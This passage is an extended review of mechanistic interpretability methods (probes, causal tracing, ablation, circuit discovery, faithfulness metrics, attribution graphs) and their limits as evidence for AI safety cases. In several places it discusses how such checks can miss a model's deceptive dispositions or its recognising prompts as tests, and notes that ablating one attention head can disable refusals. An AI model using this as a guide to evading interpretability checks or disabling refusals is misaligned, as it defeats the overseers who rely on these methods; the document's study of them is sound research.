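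The new mechanists also disagree about what an explanation is. Craver defends the ontic conception, which goes back to Wesley Salmon and holds that the mechanism itself explains the phenomenon, while texts and diagrams only describe the mechanism. Bechtel defends the epistemic conception, which holds that people explain a phenomenon by using texts, diagrams and other representations to understand it.

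Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight in a neural network and can compute every activation exactly, but still don't understand the system. An ontic theorist can say that the explanation is already there in the network, even if nobody has described it. For an epistemic theorist, there is no explanation until somebody can reason with one. The existence of a dangerous mechanism depends only on the network, but a safety reviewer's grounds for believing there isn't one also depend on what the reviewer can follow or check.

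### An absence has no mechanism of its own

Craver and colleagues write that "there is no mechanism of the worm or of its central nervous system," only mechanisms of the things the worm does, such as backing up when touched. We can identify the parts of a stopped clock only because we think of it running and ask what contributes to that. By the same reasoning, a language model has mechanisms only for particular behaviours, such as completing a rhyme or refusing a request. An explanation can therefore be complete for one behaviour of a network and omit nearly everything that another behaviour depends on.

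Whether the override counts as part of the mechanism depends on which phenomenon is being explained, even though the network stays the same. Suppose the phenomenon is the adder's behaviour on the 99 pairs it gets right. Switching between these pairs never activates the override, so it fails half of the mutual manipulability test and doesn't qualify. If the phenomenon is the adder's behaviour on all hundred pairs, the override passes, because changing the input to 7 and 3 activates it, and removing it then changes the answer from 1 to 0. A researcher could also have discovered the override's effect by patching its activation from 7 and 3 into another pair, but only after running the network on 7 and 3, the input that reveals the override.

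An absence claim, such as "The model does not deceive its users," supplies no phenomenon to explain. The mechanist account provides no instructions for finding the parts responsible for something that doesn't happen.

Craver does require explanations to cover some non-events. He says a researcher must know a phenomenon's inhibiting conditions, those under which it fails to occur, to characterise it fully. Tetrodotoxin, for example, stops neurons from firing by blocking their sodium channels. But an explanation of this kind describes the mechanism for firing and what interrupts it, so it applies only to neurons that can fire. It also fits the corrected adder, which gives the right answer for 7 and 3 because the corrector cancels the override. The plain adder has no mechanism that prevents the error, because nothing in it would produce the error. A search for the mechanism behind the missing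 error would therefore succeed only in the corrected adder, which someone can break by deleting the corrector.

An explanation can also cite an omission. Woodward counts whatever makes a difference as a cause, and Siegel and Craver accept that omissions can be causes. For example, a car may stop because there is no petrol in the tank. Google DeepMind's inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had this form. Such explanations can be sound, but they replace the claim that a behaviour is absent with the claim that an ingredient is absent. They therefore help only if, as with petrol, the missing ingredient is easier to check for than the behaviour.

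Explanation by constraint can cover more cases. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, and describing how she handed them out would add nothing to that explanation. The same explanation applies to every way she could try to share them, including those she never tried.

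Something similar is possible for a network. Suppose every route from the digits to the output in some version of the adder passes through their sum. Since 7 and 3 have the same sum as 3 and 7, this network must give both pairs the same answer, so it can't have an exception for only one order. The argument covers all inputs without sampling or finding a mechanism for the exception's absence. But it depends on there being no other route. An examiner could check that from the connections in a small network, but the wiring alone rules out few routes in a transformer, because its components write to and read from one running total.

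The account's best practical advice for absence claims is to describe the phenomenon as broadly as possible. Craver asks for the conditions that trigger, prevent or alter a behaviour, as well as unusual conditions that may occur only in a laboratory. Two proposed mechanisms can both fit a neuron's normal behaviour but imply different behaviour under these other conditions. He also wants an explanation to account for side effects, such as the tiny movement of charge that accompanies the opening of a sodium channel. This movement seems to play no part in a neuron's signalling, but any correct account of the channel has to explain it. A safety examiner who followed this advice would study a model after retraining, with damaged components and on strange inputs, and would treat an unexplained activation as a problem even if the outputs looked normal.

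### Applying the account to AI

Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires this kind of breadth. Many tools for explaining AI answer one question in one context, such as which features of a loan application led to its rejection. Such answers don't explain how the system works as a whole, which they think people need to understand to anticipate its behaviour on new inputs. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. They say ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

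Kästner and Crook's main case is a study of InceptionV1, another image model, by Chris Olah and colleagues. The researchers grouped the neurons in its first five convolutional layers by what activated them, then traced how simple line detectors combine into curve detectors. The curve circuit involves about 50,000 parameters. To rule out that the neurons were detecting particular curved objects, the researchers tested the neurons on artificial images and found that colour and fill made no difference. They also set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

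The study is good evidence that researchers can find out how a network detects curves. It is weaker evidence for Kästner and Crook's larger claim, because it explains one ability in the early layers of an image model, and they want to understand whole systems. They reply that although large models are complex, the same patterns recur many times within them, researchers can automate some of the work, and findings may transfer between similar models. To the objection that a network may not divide into parts with distinct functions, they reply that this is a matter of degree and that researchers can only find out by trying. They concede that mechanistic knowledge won't predict everything a model does once people use it. They also decline to say how much understanding is enough, because society wants too many different things from AI for one general criterion. That is reasonable for explanation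 in general, but it leaves anyone writing a safety case without a threshold.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations in terms of a larger set of candidate features, find that one feature splits into several when they change the settings. Williams and colleagues compare this with biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies molecules, and neither has the only real mechanism. Many researchers instead treat the splitting as a failure to find the true features. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, a division that works well for steering a model's tone may be useless for detecting deception,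 and anyone making a safety case has to justify the division they use. They also object to treating behavioural research as inferior to studying a model's internals. Careful study of edge cases and patterns of failure shows what a mechanistic explanation has to account for and helps researchers choose between rival explanations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition of the field itself. Mechanistic interpretability, on their account, seeks explanations of neural networks that are

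- model-level, about the network and not the software around it;
- ontic, referring to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic, giving the steps from cause to effect without unexplained gaps;
- falsifiable, so that evidence could show them to be wrong.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's intermediate steps to closely match the model's activations at each layer. A stored list of the adder's answers would be faithful in the first sense but not the second.

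Explanatory faithfulness comes close to a how-actually model, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it over a particular distribution of inputs. If that distribution leaves out 7 and 3, an explanation of the adder that never mentions the override is perfectly faithful, because the override affects no other input. If it weights all hundred pairs equally, the same explanation is 99% accurate. They accept that what counts as a good explanation depends on its purpose, and that a guarantee about a critical system needs more precision than a rough attempt to steer one. They also acknowledge a limit that follows from the first part of their definition. People use models inside larger systems, with tools, automated prompts and sometimes other models, and an explanation of the network alone may not explain what such a system does.

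## What does locating a behaviour inside a model establish?

The new mechanists want an explanation to describe what the parts of a mechanism do and how they work together. The localization standard requires only identifying which parts a behaviour depends on. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) observes that many studies meet only this standard and treat a list of components with a causal effect as a full mechanistic explanation.

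A list of these components is easy to make, because a researcher can test a component by running the network again with that component changed, without training anything or knowing what the component does. The evidence is also causal. And the list seems useful for repair. If a few layers store a dangerous piece of knowledge, developers could change those layers and leave the rest alone. This last advantage matters most for absence claims, since a developer who had found and removed a capability would have a reason to say it was gone.

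### Probes

Another way to locate information, which takes even less compute, is to train a probe. This is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a component's activations. If the probe predicts tense well on new inputs, the activations carry information about it.

The network may still make no use of information that a probe can read from it. In the adder, a probe on the sum component can detect whether the sum is 15 or more, because it only has to compare one number with 15. Nothing in the network depends on whether the sum reaches 15, and it subtracts ten from both 12 and 16.

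Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that language models encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they were trained on, and that a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how much a property matters to the model's behaviour. Similarly, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

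A probe's failure to detect a property is also weak evidence that the network doesn't encode it. The encoding may be too complicated for the probe, or the probe's training examples may not have included the cases that matter.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used interventions to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". It has four steps:

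1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the prompt and records all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. The researcher repeats the corrupted run but restores one activation, at one layer and one position in the text, to its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues as usual.
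4. The researcher measures how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Repeating the last two steps for every layer and position produces a map of where restoration helps. The method uses two quantities:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

For a similar prompt in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.5, the indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the total effect of 0.922.

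Over 1,000 facts, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last word-piece of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half. That position comes well before the point where the model has to answer. The contribution of MLP blocks there peaked at 6.6 points, and that of attention at 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

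They tested this idea with ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer so that the model retrieves a different fact about a subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The causal search therefore appeared to have found where the model stored its facts.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

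A successful edit at the traced location is weak evidence that the location is special if the same edit would also have worked elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers. If a model stores facts where tracing locates them, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

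At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

| Information used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
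| Both | 94.8% |

For someone who already knows which layer ROME is editing, the tracing result adds almost nothing.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The strongest positive relationship came from an artificial task that added noise to the subject, as causal tracing itself does. The erasure result is the most relevant to safety, because a developer trying to remove dangerous knowledge would be doing something similar.

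Causal tracing identifies where the model carries information during a run, whereas an editor wants to know where changing the weights will best alter the answer. Hase and colleagues think these are different questions, and they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. An edit at one layer may override information that has built up over several others. Tracing did help to show that the last word-piece of the subject matters, and ROME works better on average when it targets that position. The experiments covered only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so localization might be a better guide to repairing other behaviours. A developer who relies on it would have to show this by comparing edits at the located component with edits elsewhere.

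### Compensation and recovery

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred answer. The second was how far that score fell when the layer was ablated by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers also lose an input they may need, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

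The reason was that later layers changed their behaviour. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more and compensated for part of the loss. Some MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain why it learned to have backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of compensation for individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes. It was usually partial and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original loss, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

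Suppose the adder had two identical carry components and subtracted ten if either held 1. Setting only one to zero would change nothing, so someone who ablated components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. But with both set to zero, the network would answer 13 instead of 3 for 8 and 5. Testing pairs would reveal this backup, but a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and a behaviour might have more than one backup, in which case testing pairs would not be enough.

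Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined ablations in a small network that played Space Invaders. Silencing one neuron hardly affected the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. They then removed many combinations of neurons and averaged each neuron's contribution across them to get its Shapley value. The neuron that had hardly affected the score when silenced alone had the highest Shapley value in the network.

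Compensation happens within a single run, but retraining can restore a lost ability more permanently. This is a problem for unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Researchers have repeatedly found that a modest amount of retraining brings much of the knowledge back. In the most informative tests, they retrain a model on some of the removed facts and then ask it about other removed facts that are unrelated to the first set. If the model can answer, retraining can't have taught it the answers, so the information must have remained in the weights. Results differ between methods, and models that never saw the material during training tend to need more retraining to acquire it.

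If ablating a component stops a model from giving an answer, that component may be part of the route to the output while the knowledge is stored elsewhere. Removing the component could therefore support the claim that the model won't answer certain prompts, but not the stronger claim that the model lacks the capability.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Knowing that a part is necessary can give a false idea of what it does, even when no other part compensates for its removal. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502 microprocessor. Engineers understand this chip completely, so the researchers could check their findings against how it actually works.

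Jonas and Kording removed each of a microprocessor's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only some of the games, and a few of these transistors affected just one. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

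Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, which only one game happened to need at startup. Recording the transistors' activity was also misleading. A few switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none was directly involved in setting it.

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. Suppose that ablating an attention head stops a model from deceiving people in three test scenarios. The head might keep track of what each person in a conversation knows, which a model needs for both deception and teaching. Calling it a deception head would misrepresent both the head and deception. Absence claims need the same caution, since a fourth game might have needed some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing.

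### Starting from a hypothesis

Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors might have taught them more if they had isolated a single function, for example by making the chip repeat one mathematical operation. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues develop this point. They object that the chip study tested no hypothesis about what the games required, and that it treated about ten seconds of startup, with nobody playing, as the chip's behaviour. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would begin with the game, noting how characters move, how the score changes and how the game responds to the joystick. The engineer could then ask which parts of the chip produce each of these behaviours.

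Their best example is the barn owl, which can locate a sound in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that a brain could measure this difference by delaying the signals by various amounts and feeding them to neurons that respond only when both signals arrive together. The neuron that responds then indicates the direction. Because experimenters knew what to look for, they could find these delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so a plausible hypothesis still has to be tested on the animal in question.

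*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies, which examine the effects of brain damage, on similar grounds. It argues that their main contribution has been to identify the mind's functional sub-components, and that finding specialised brain areas has mattered less. If damage impairs one ability and spares another, the two probably don't rely on all the same processes, wherever in the brain those processes occur.

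For neural networks, Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation a component performs, then predict what an intervention will change and what it will leave alone. In the adder, if a component holds the carry, setting it to zero should make the network return the full sum for all 45 pairs that add up to ten or more, and leave its answers for the other 55 unchanged. This is much easier to refute than a prediction that some answers will change.

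The prediction holds for 99 pairs. For 7 and 3, the network should return 10, but it still returns 1 because of the override. A researcher who tried that pair would learn that something else was affecting the answer.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows how little an ablation study assumes by modelling it with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the component is ablated. None of these variables represents what the component computes, so a researcher who describes that computation is doing more than localization.

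### What a safety case can take from localization

Suppose an examiner sets each of the adder's components to zero in turn and counts how many of the hundred answers change. Zeroing the sum component changes 98 answers, zeroing the carry component changes 44, and zeroing the override changes one. If the examiner ignores components that affect fewer than 5% of answers, the examiner will leave the override out of the explanation. If the examiner is looking for components the network needs to add correctly, the override will be left out at any threshold, because removing it makes the network more accurate.

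Ranking components by their largest effect on any single input would solve both problems only if the inputs included 7 and 3. When localization is used to support a claim that a behaviour is absent, it can therefore miss whatever the test inputs don't trigger, just as behavioural testing can.

Localization can support a claim that a component matters for a behaviour on the inputs tested, which can be important in a safety case. If ablating one attention head makes a model comply with 400 out of 500 harmful requests that it normally refuses, its refusals of those 400 depend on a part that anyone with the weights could disable. Ablation can also refute an absence claim that covers such modifications, as deleting the corrector does for the corrected adder.

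Locating a behaviour can't establish that the model has no other way to produce it, since a backup may take over when the located components are removed, or retraining may restore the behaviour. It also can't show that a component that made no difference in the tests is harmless on other inputs. Even showing that the located components are enough to produce the behaviour requires a different experiment, in which the researcher keeps those components and removes the influence of everything else.

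## Does a circuit that reproduces a behaviour explain it?

The faithful reproduction standard requires an experiment that localization leaves out, in which the researcher keeps only the chosen components running and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour. If it does, an examiner might hope to study a few dozen components instead of the whole network.

### How researchers find a circuit

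Researchers usually start with a narrow task and a set of prompts for it. They pair each prompt with a contrast prompt, which often calls for a different answer, and choose a metric, such as how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. They then treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to a later component.

The direct way to score an edge is to patch in its value from the contrast prompt and measure how far the metric falls. This takes at least one run per edge, which is too slow for large models. Barez and colleagues describe two automated methods. ACDC deletes edges one at a time and restores any whose removal damages the behaviour, so its result can depend on the order of deletion and on how much damage the researcher tolerates. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which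 measure how the metric responds to very small changes. It is much faster, but it can misjudge large changes and edges that work together.

The researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit, then runs the network with everything else ablated or patched.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification. A simple algorithm solves it by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains.

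Their metric was the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model computes for each possible next word-piece before converting the scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of the sentences.

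The researchers worked backwards from the logits, looking first for attention heads that affected them directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | Looks back from the second "John" to the first and passes on its position |
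| Induction | Also signals that "John" is a repeat, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition | Steers the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the ordinary name movers stop working |

This account goes well beyond localization because it assigns each class a job. The researchers tested several of these jobs separately. For example, if name movers copy names, feeding a name through one should raise that name's score. For each of the three name movers, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

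### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. To compute F(C), they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences containing three different names. This kept information about the grammar but removed information about which name was repeated.

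A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so researchers usually quote the circuit's faithfulness as 87%. All the MLP blocks stayed in place during this test. Ablating every MLP block after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are not enough by themselves.

Faithfulness can miss backups. Take the adder with a backup carry component. A circuit with only one of its two carry components is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that component from both the circuit and the network, the circuit answers 13 for 8 and 5 while the network still answers 3. Completeness requires the two to keep matching under damage. For every subset K of the circuit, this should be small:

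|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some. The score was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. They then searched for subsets with high scores by adding to K whichever head increased the score most. The highest score they found was 3.09, a difference between the circuit and the model nearly as large as the model's original preference for the right name. The subsets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain most of them.

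Minimality checks that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some subset K whose removal makes v matter, so that this is large:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The subset is necessary because a backup may matter only after the main component has been removed. Every head passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the model's original logit difference.

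A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have preferred it, even though tests on random subsets easily showed it was incomplete. The backups are important in the real model, where the logit difference fell by only 5% when the researchers ablated all three name movers.

The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure. Since the model depends on detecting which name is repeated, they repeated the other name too, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the sentence in which John gives away the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.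 Still, a circuit that suggests where a model will fail is useful to a safety tester.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues score a set of components S in two ways. Let P be average performance on the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − P(S ablated) / P(whole model)

sufficiency = P(everything except S ablated) / P(whole model)

Let S be the adder's sum and carry components, and let P be the number of pairs the adder gets right. The whole network gets 99 right. With both components set to zero, it answers 0 for every pair except 7 and 3, and so gets nine right. The necessity score is therefore 1 − 9/99, or 0.91. With only the override set to zero, it gets all 100 right. The sufficiency score is therefore 100/99, or 1.01, which is above 1 because the circuit adds more accurately than the network it is supposed to explain.

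Barez and colleagues write that a circuit in a language model is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. They cite no studies for that range, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb. If it is right, 20–40% of the variance depends on something outside the circuit. They suggest that the parts left out may handle edge cases, and a dangerous disposition could be one of these. A claim that a model has no such disposition would therefore have to account for the parts outside the circuit as well as the circuit itself.

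### The score depends on the method of ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the indirect object circuit while varying details of the test. They ablated either whole components or single edges, and replaced the ablated activations with either averages or activations from another prompt. They also counted a head as part of the circuit either at every position in the sentence or only where Wang and colleagues had found it working.

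The original choices gave a score of 87%, but other reasonable choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues consider ablating edges and respecting the positions to be the closest match to what Wang and colleagues claimed, and the median score with those choices was well over 100%.

A circuit's score even depends on whether averaging across prompts comes before or after computing percentages. Suppose a model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and a circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The circuit is wrong on both prompts, but averaging first cancels the errors. Miller and colleagues found the same cancellation with the real circuit. Its scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. They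 concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Some of the disagreement between methods arises because they ablate edges in different ways. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. They knew exactly how it worked because it had been compiled from written code. One of its edges carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Patching that edge with its value from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge appears unnecessary. Setting it to zero destroys the information, and the edge appears essential. Both results are correct, because the computation depends on the positional information but that information never varies between inputs. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network,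 but they recovered the circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues judged them by the same kind of ablation the methods used.

Patching leaves in place whatever the prompts have in common, which makes it awkward for safety work. Suppose a model recognises every prompt in a study as a test. Patching from one of these prompts to another never removes that recognition, so the circuit can omit the components responsible for it and still get a faithfulness score of 100%. Anyone who cites a faithfulness score in a safety case should therefore report what the prompts had in common.

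### Many circuits in one network

Even with a fixed method and a perfect score, more than one circuit may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit on its own, and 85 circuits gave every answer correctly.

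They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total. Most of these were incompatible with one another because they differed on which steps the network performs or where it performs them. A circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour without establishing what its parts compute. Researchers test what the parts compute with interchange interventions, which compare the effects of patching a component with the effects of changing a variable in a proposed algorithm.

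When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

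These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large transformers may not have the same problem, though they think someone has to show why. They also discuss the pragmatic reply that there may be no need to choose between several explanations if they all predict a network's behaviour and help people control it. This is reasonable when the explanations agree on every input that matters. The XOR network has only four basic inputs, so its perfect circuits agree on all of them. But two circuits for a language model could match it on every test prompt and disagree on others, and an examiner could not tell from their test scores which one to trust.

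### Benchmarks and worst cases

One response to these objections is to standardise the tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark in which every method faces the same tasks and contrast prompts, with a private test set for the final score. They define faithfulness as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the average logit difference, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the network.

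Researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, so Mueller and colleagues use two measures. Both cover circuits of many sizes, where Cₖ contains a fraction k of the network's edges:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR measures how well the circuits perform the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far they depart from the network in either direction, and 0 is best. The difference matters for the adder because leaving out the override improves the circuit's performance but makes it a worse copy of the network. An examiner investigating bad behaviour needs a measure like CMD.

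On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75 and the best methods had 0.02 or 0.03. On a set of hard school science questions, random circuits in a model with 8 billion parameters had a CMD of 0.74 and the best result was 0.18. These methods clearly find something real about how the models work on the benchmark's prompts.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a circuit they had specified, so they could check whether each method ranked the true edges above the others. The best method scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Exact patching of each edge, which had the lowest CMD on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, scored only 0.28. They suggest its score was low partly because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Still, closely matching one model's behaviour didn't guarantee that a method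 would find the right edges in another.

Researchers using the benchmark have also noticed unstable results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on it, in which one team found that an edge could appear to help the model on one sample of prompts and hurt it on another from the same task. The team recalculated the edges' scores on many resampled sets of prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave some of the competition's lowest CMD scores, although on multiple-choice questions in one model the team's CMD was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of an older method.

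Another response is to report more than an average. Miller and colleagues urge researchers to include worst-case results, and argue that a good circuit's score should vary little from prompt to prompt. Barez and colleagues recommend rewording the prompts and repeating the search with different random seeds to see whether the findings hold. Such reporting would have exposed the cancelling errors in the indirect object circuit much earlier. But the worst case among the tested prompts may be much better than the worst case among all prompts. These measures therefore make the evidence about the tested behaviour more reliable without extending it to other behaviour.

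### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLP blocks each do many unrelated jobs, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built circuits from smaller units called features. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using millions of these features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The model with the transcoder in place of its MLP blocks is called a replacement model.

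The replacement is imperfect. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model's replacement by itself, its top prediction for the next word-piece matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text.

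To study a single prompt, they measure the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as an error node. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head draws information from, at their values in the original model. The result, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The error nodes guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the explanation is right. A local replacement for the adder could consist of the sum, the carry and an error node. The error node would be 1 for the pair 7 and 3, and 0 for the other 99 pairs. An examiner who ran that pair would at least see that the explanation was missing something, which an average score could hide.

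An attribution graph, drawn from the local replacement model, shows how strongly each active feature or error node contributes to later features and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to "Austin", and there was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". This intervention is much better evidence than the graph alone, because it shows that the original model also uses the intermediate step.

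Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published examples are success cases, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that lets other researchers draw these graphs for popular open-weight models.

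Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more broadly by ablating features in the original model. The influence a graph assigned to one feature over another correlated with the measured effect at 0.72. When they made the same changes to activations in the original model and the local replacement model, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged over subsequent layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

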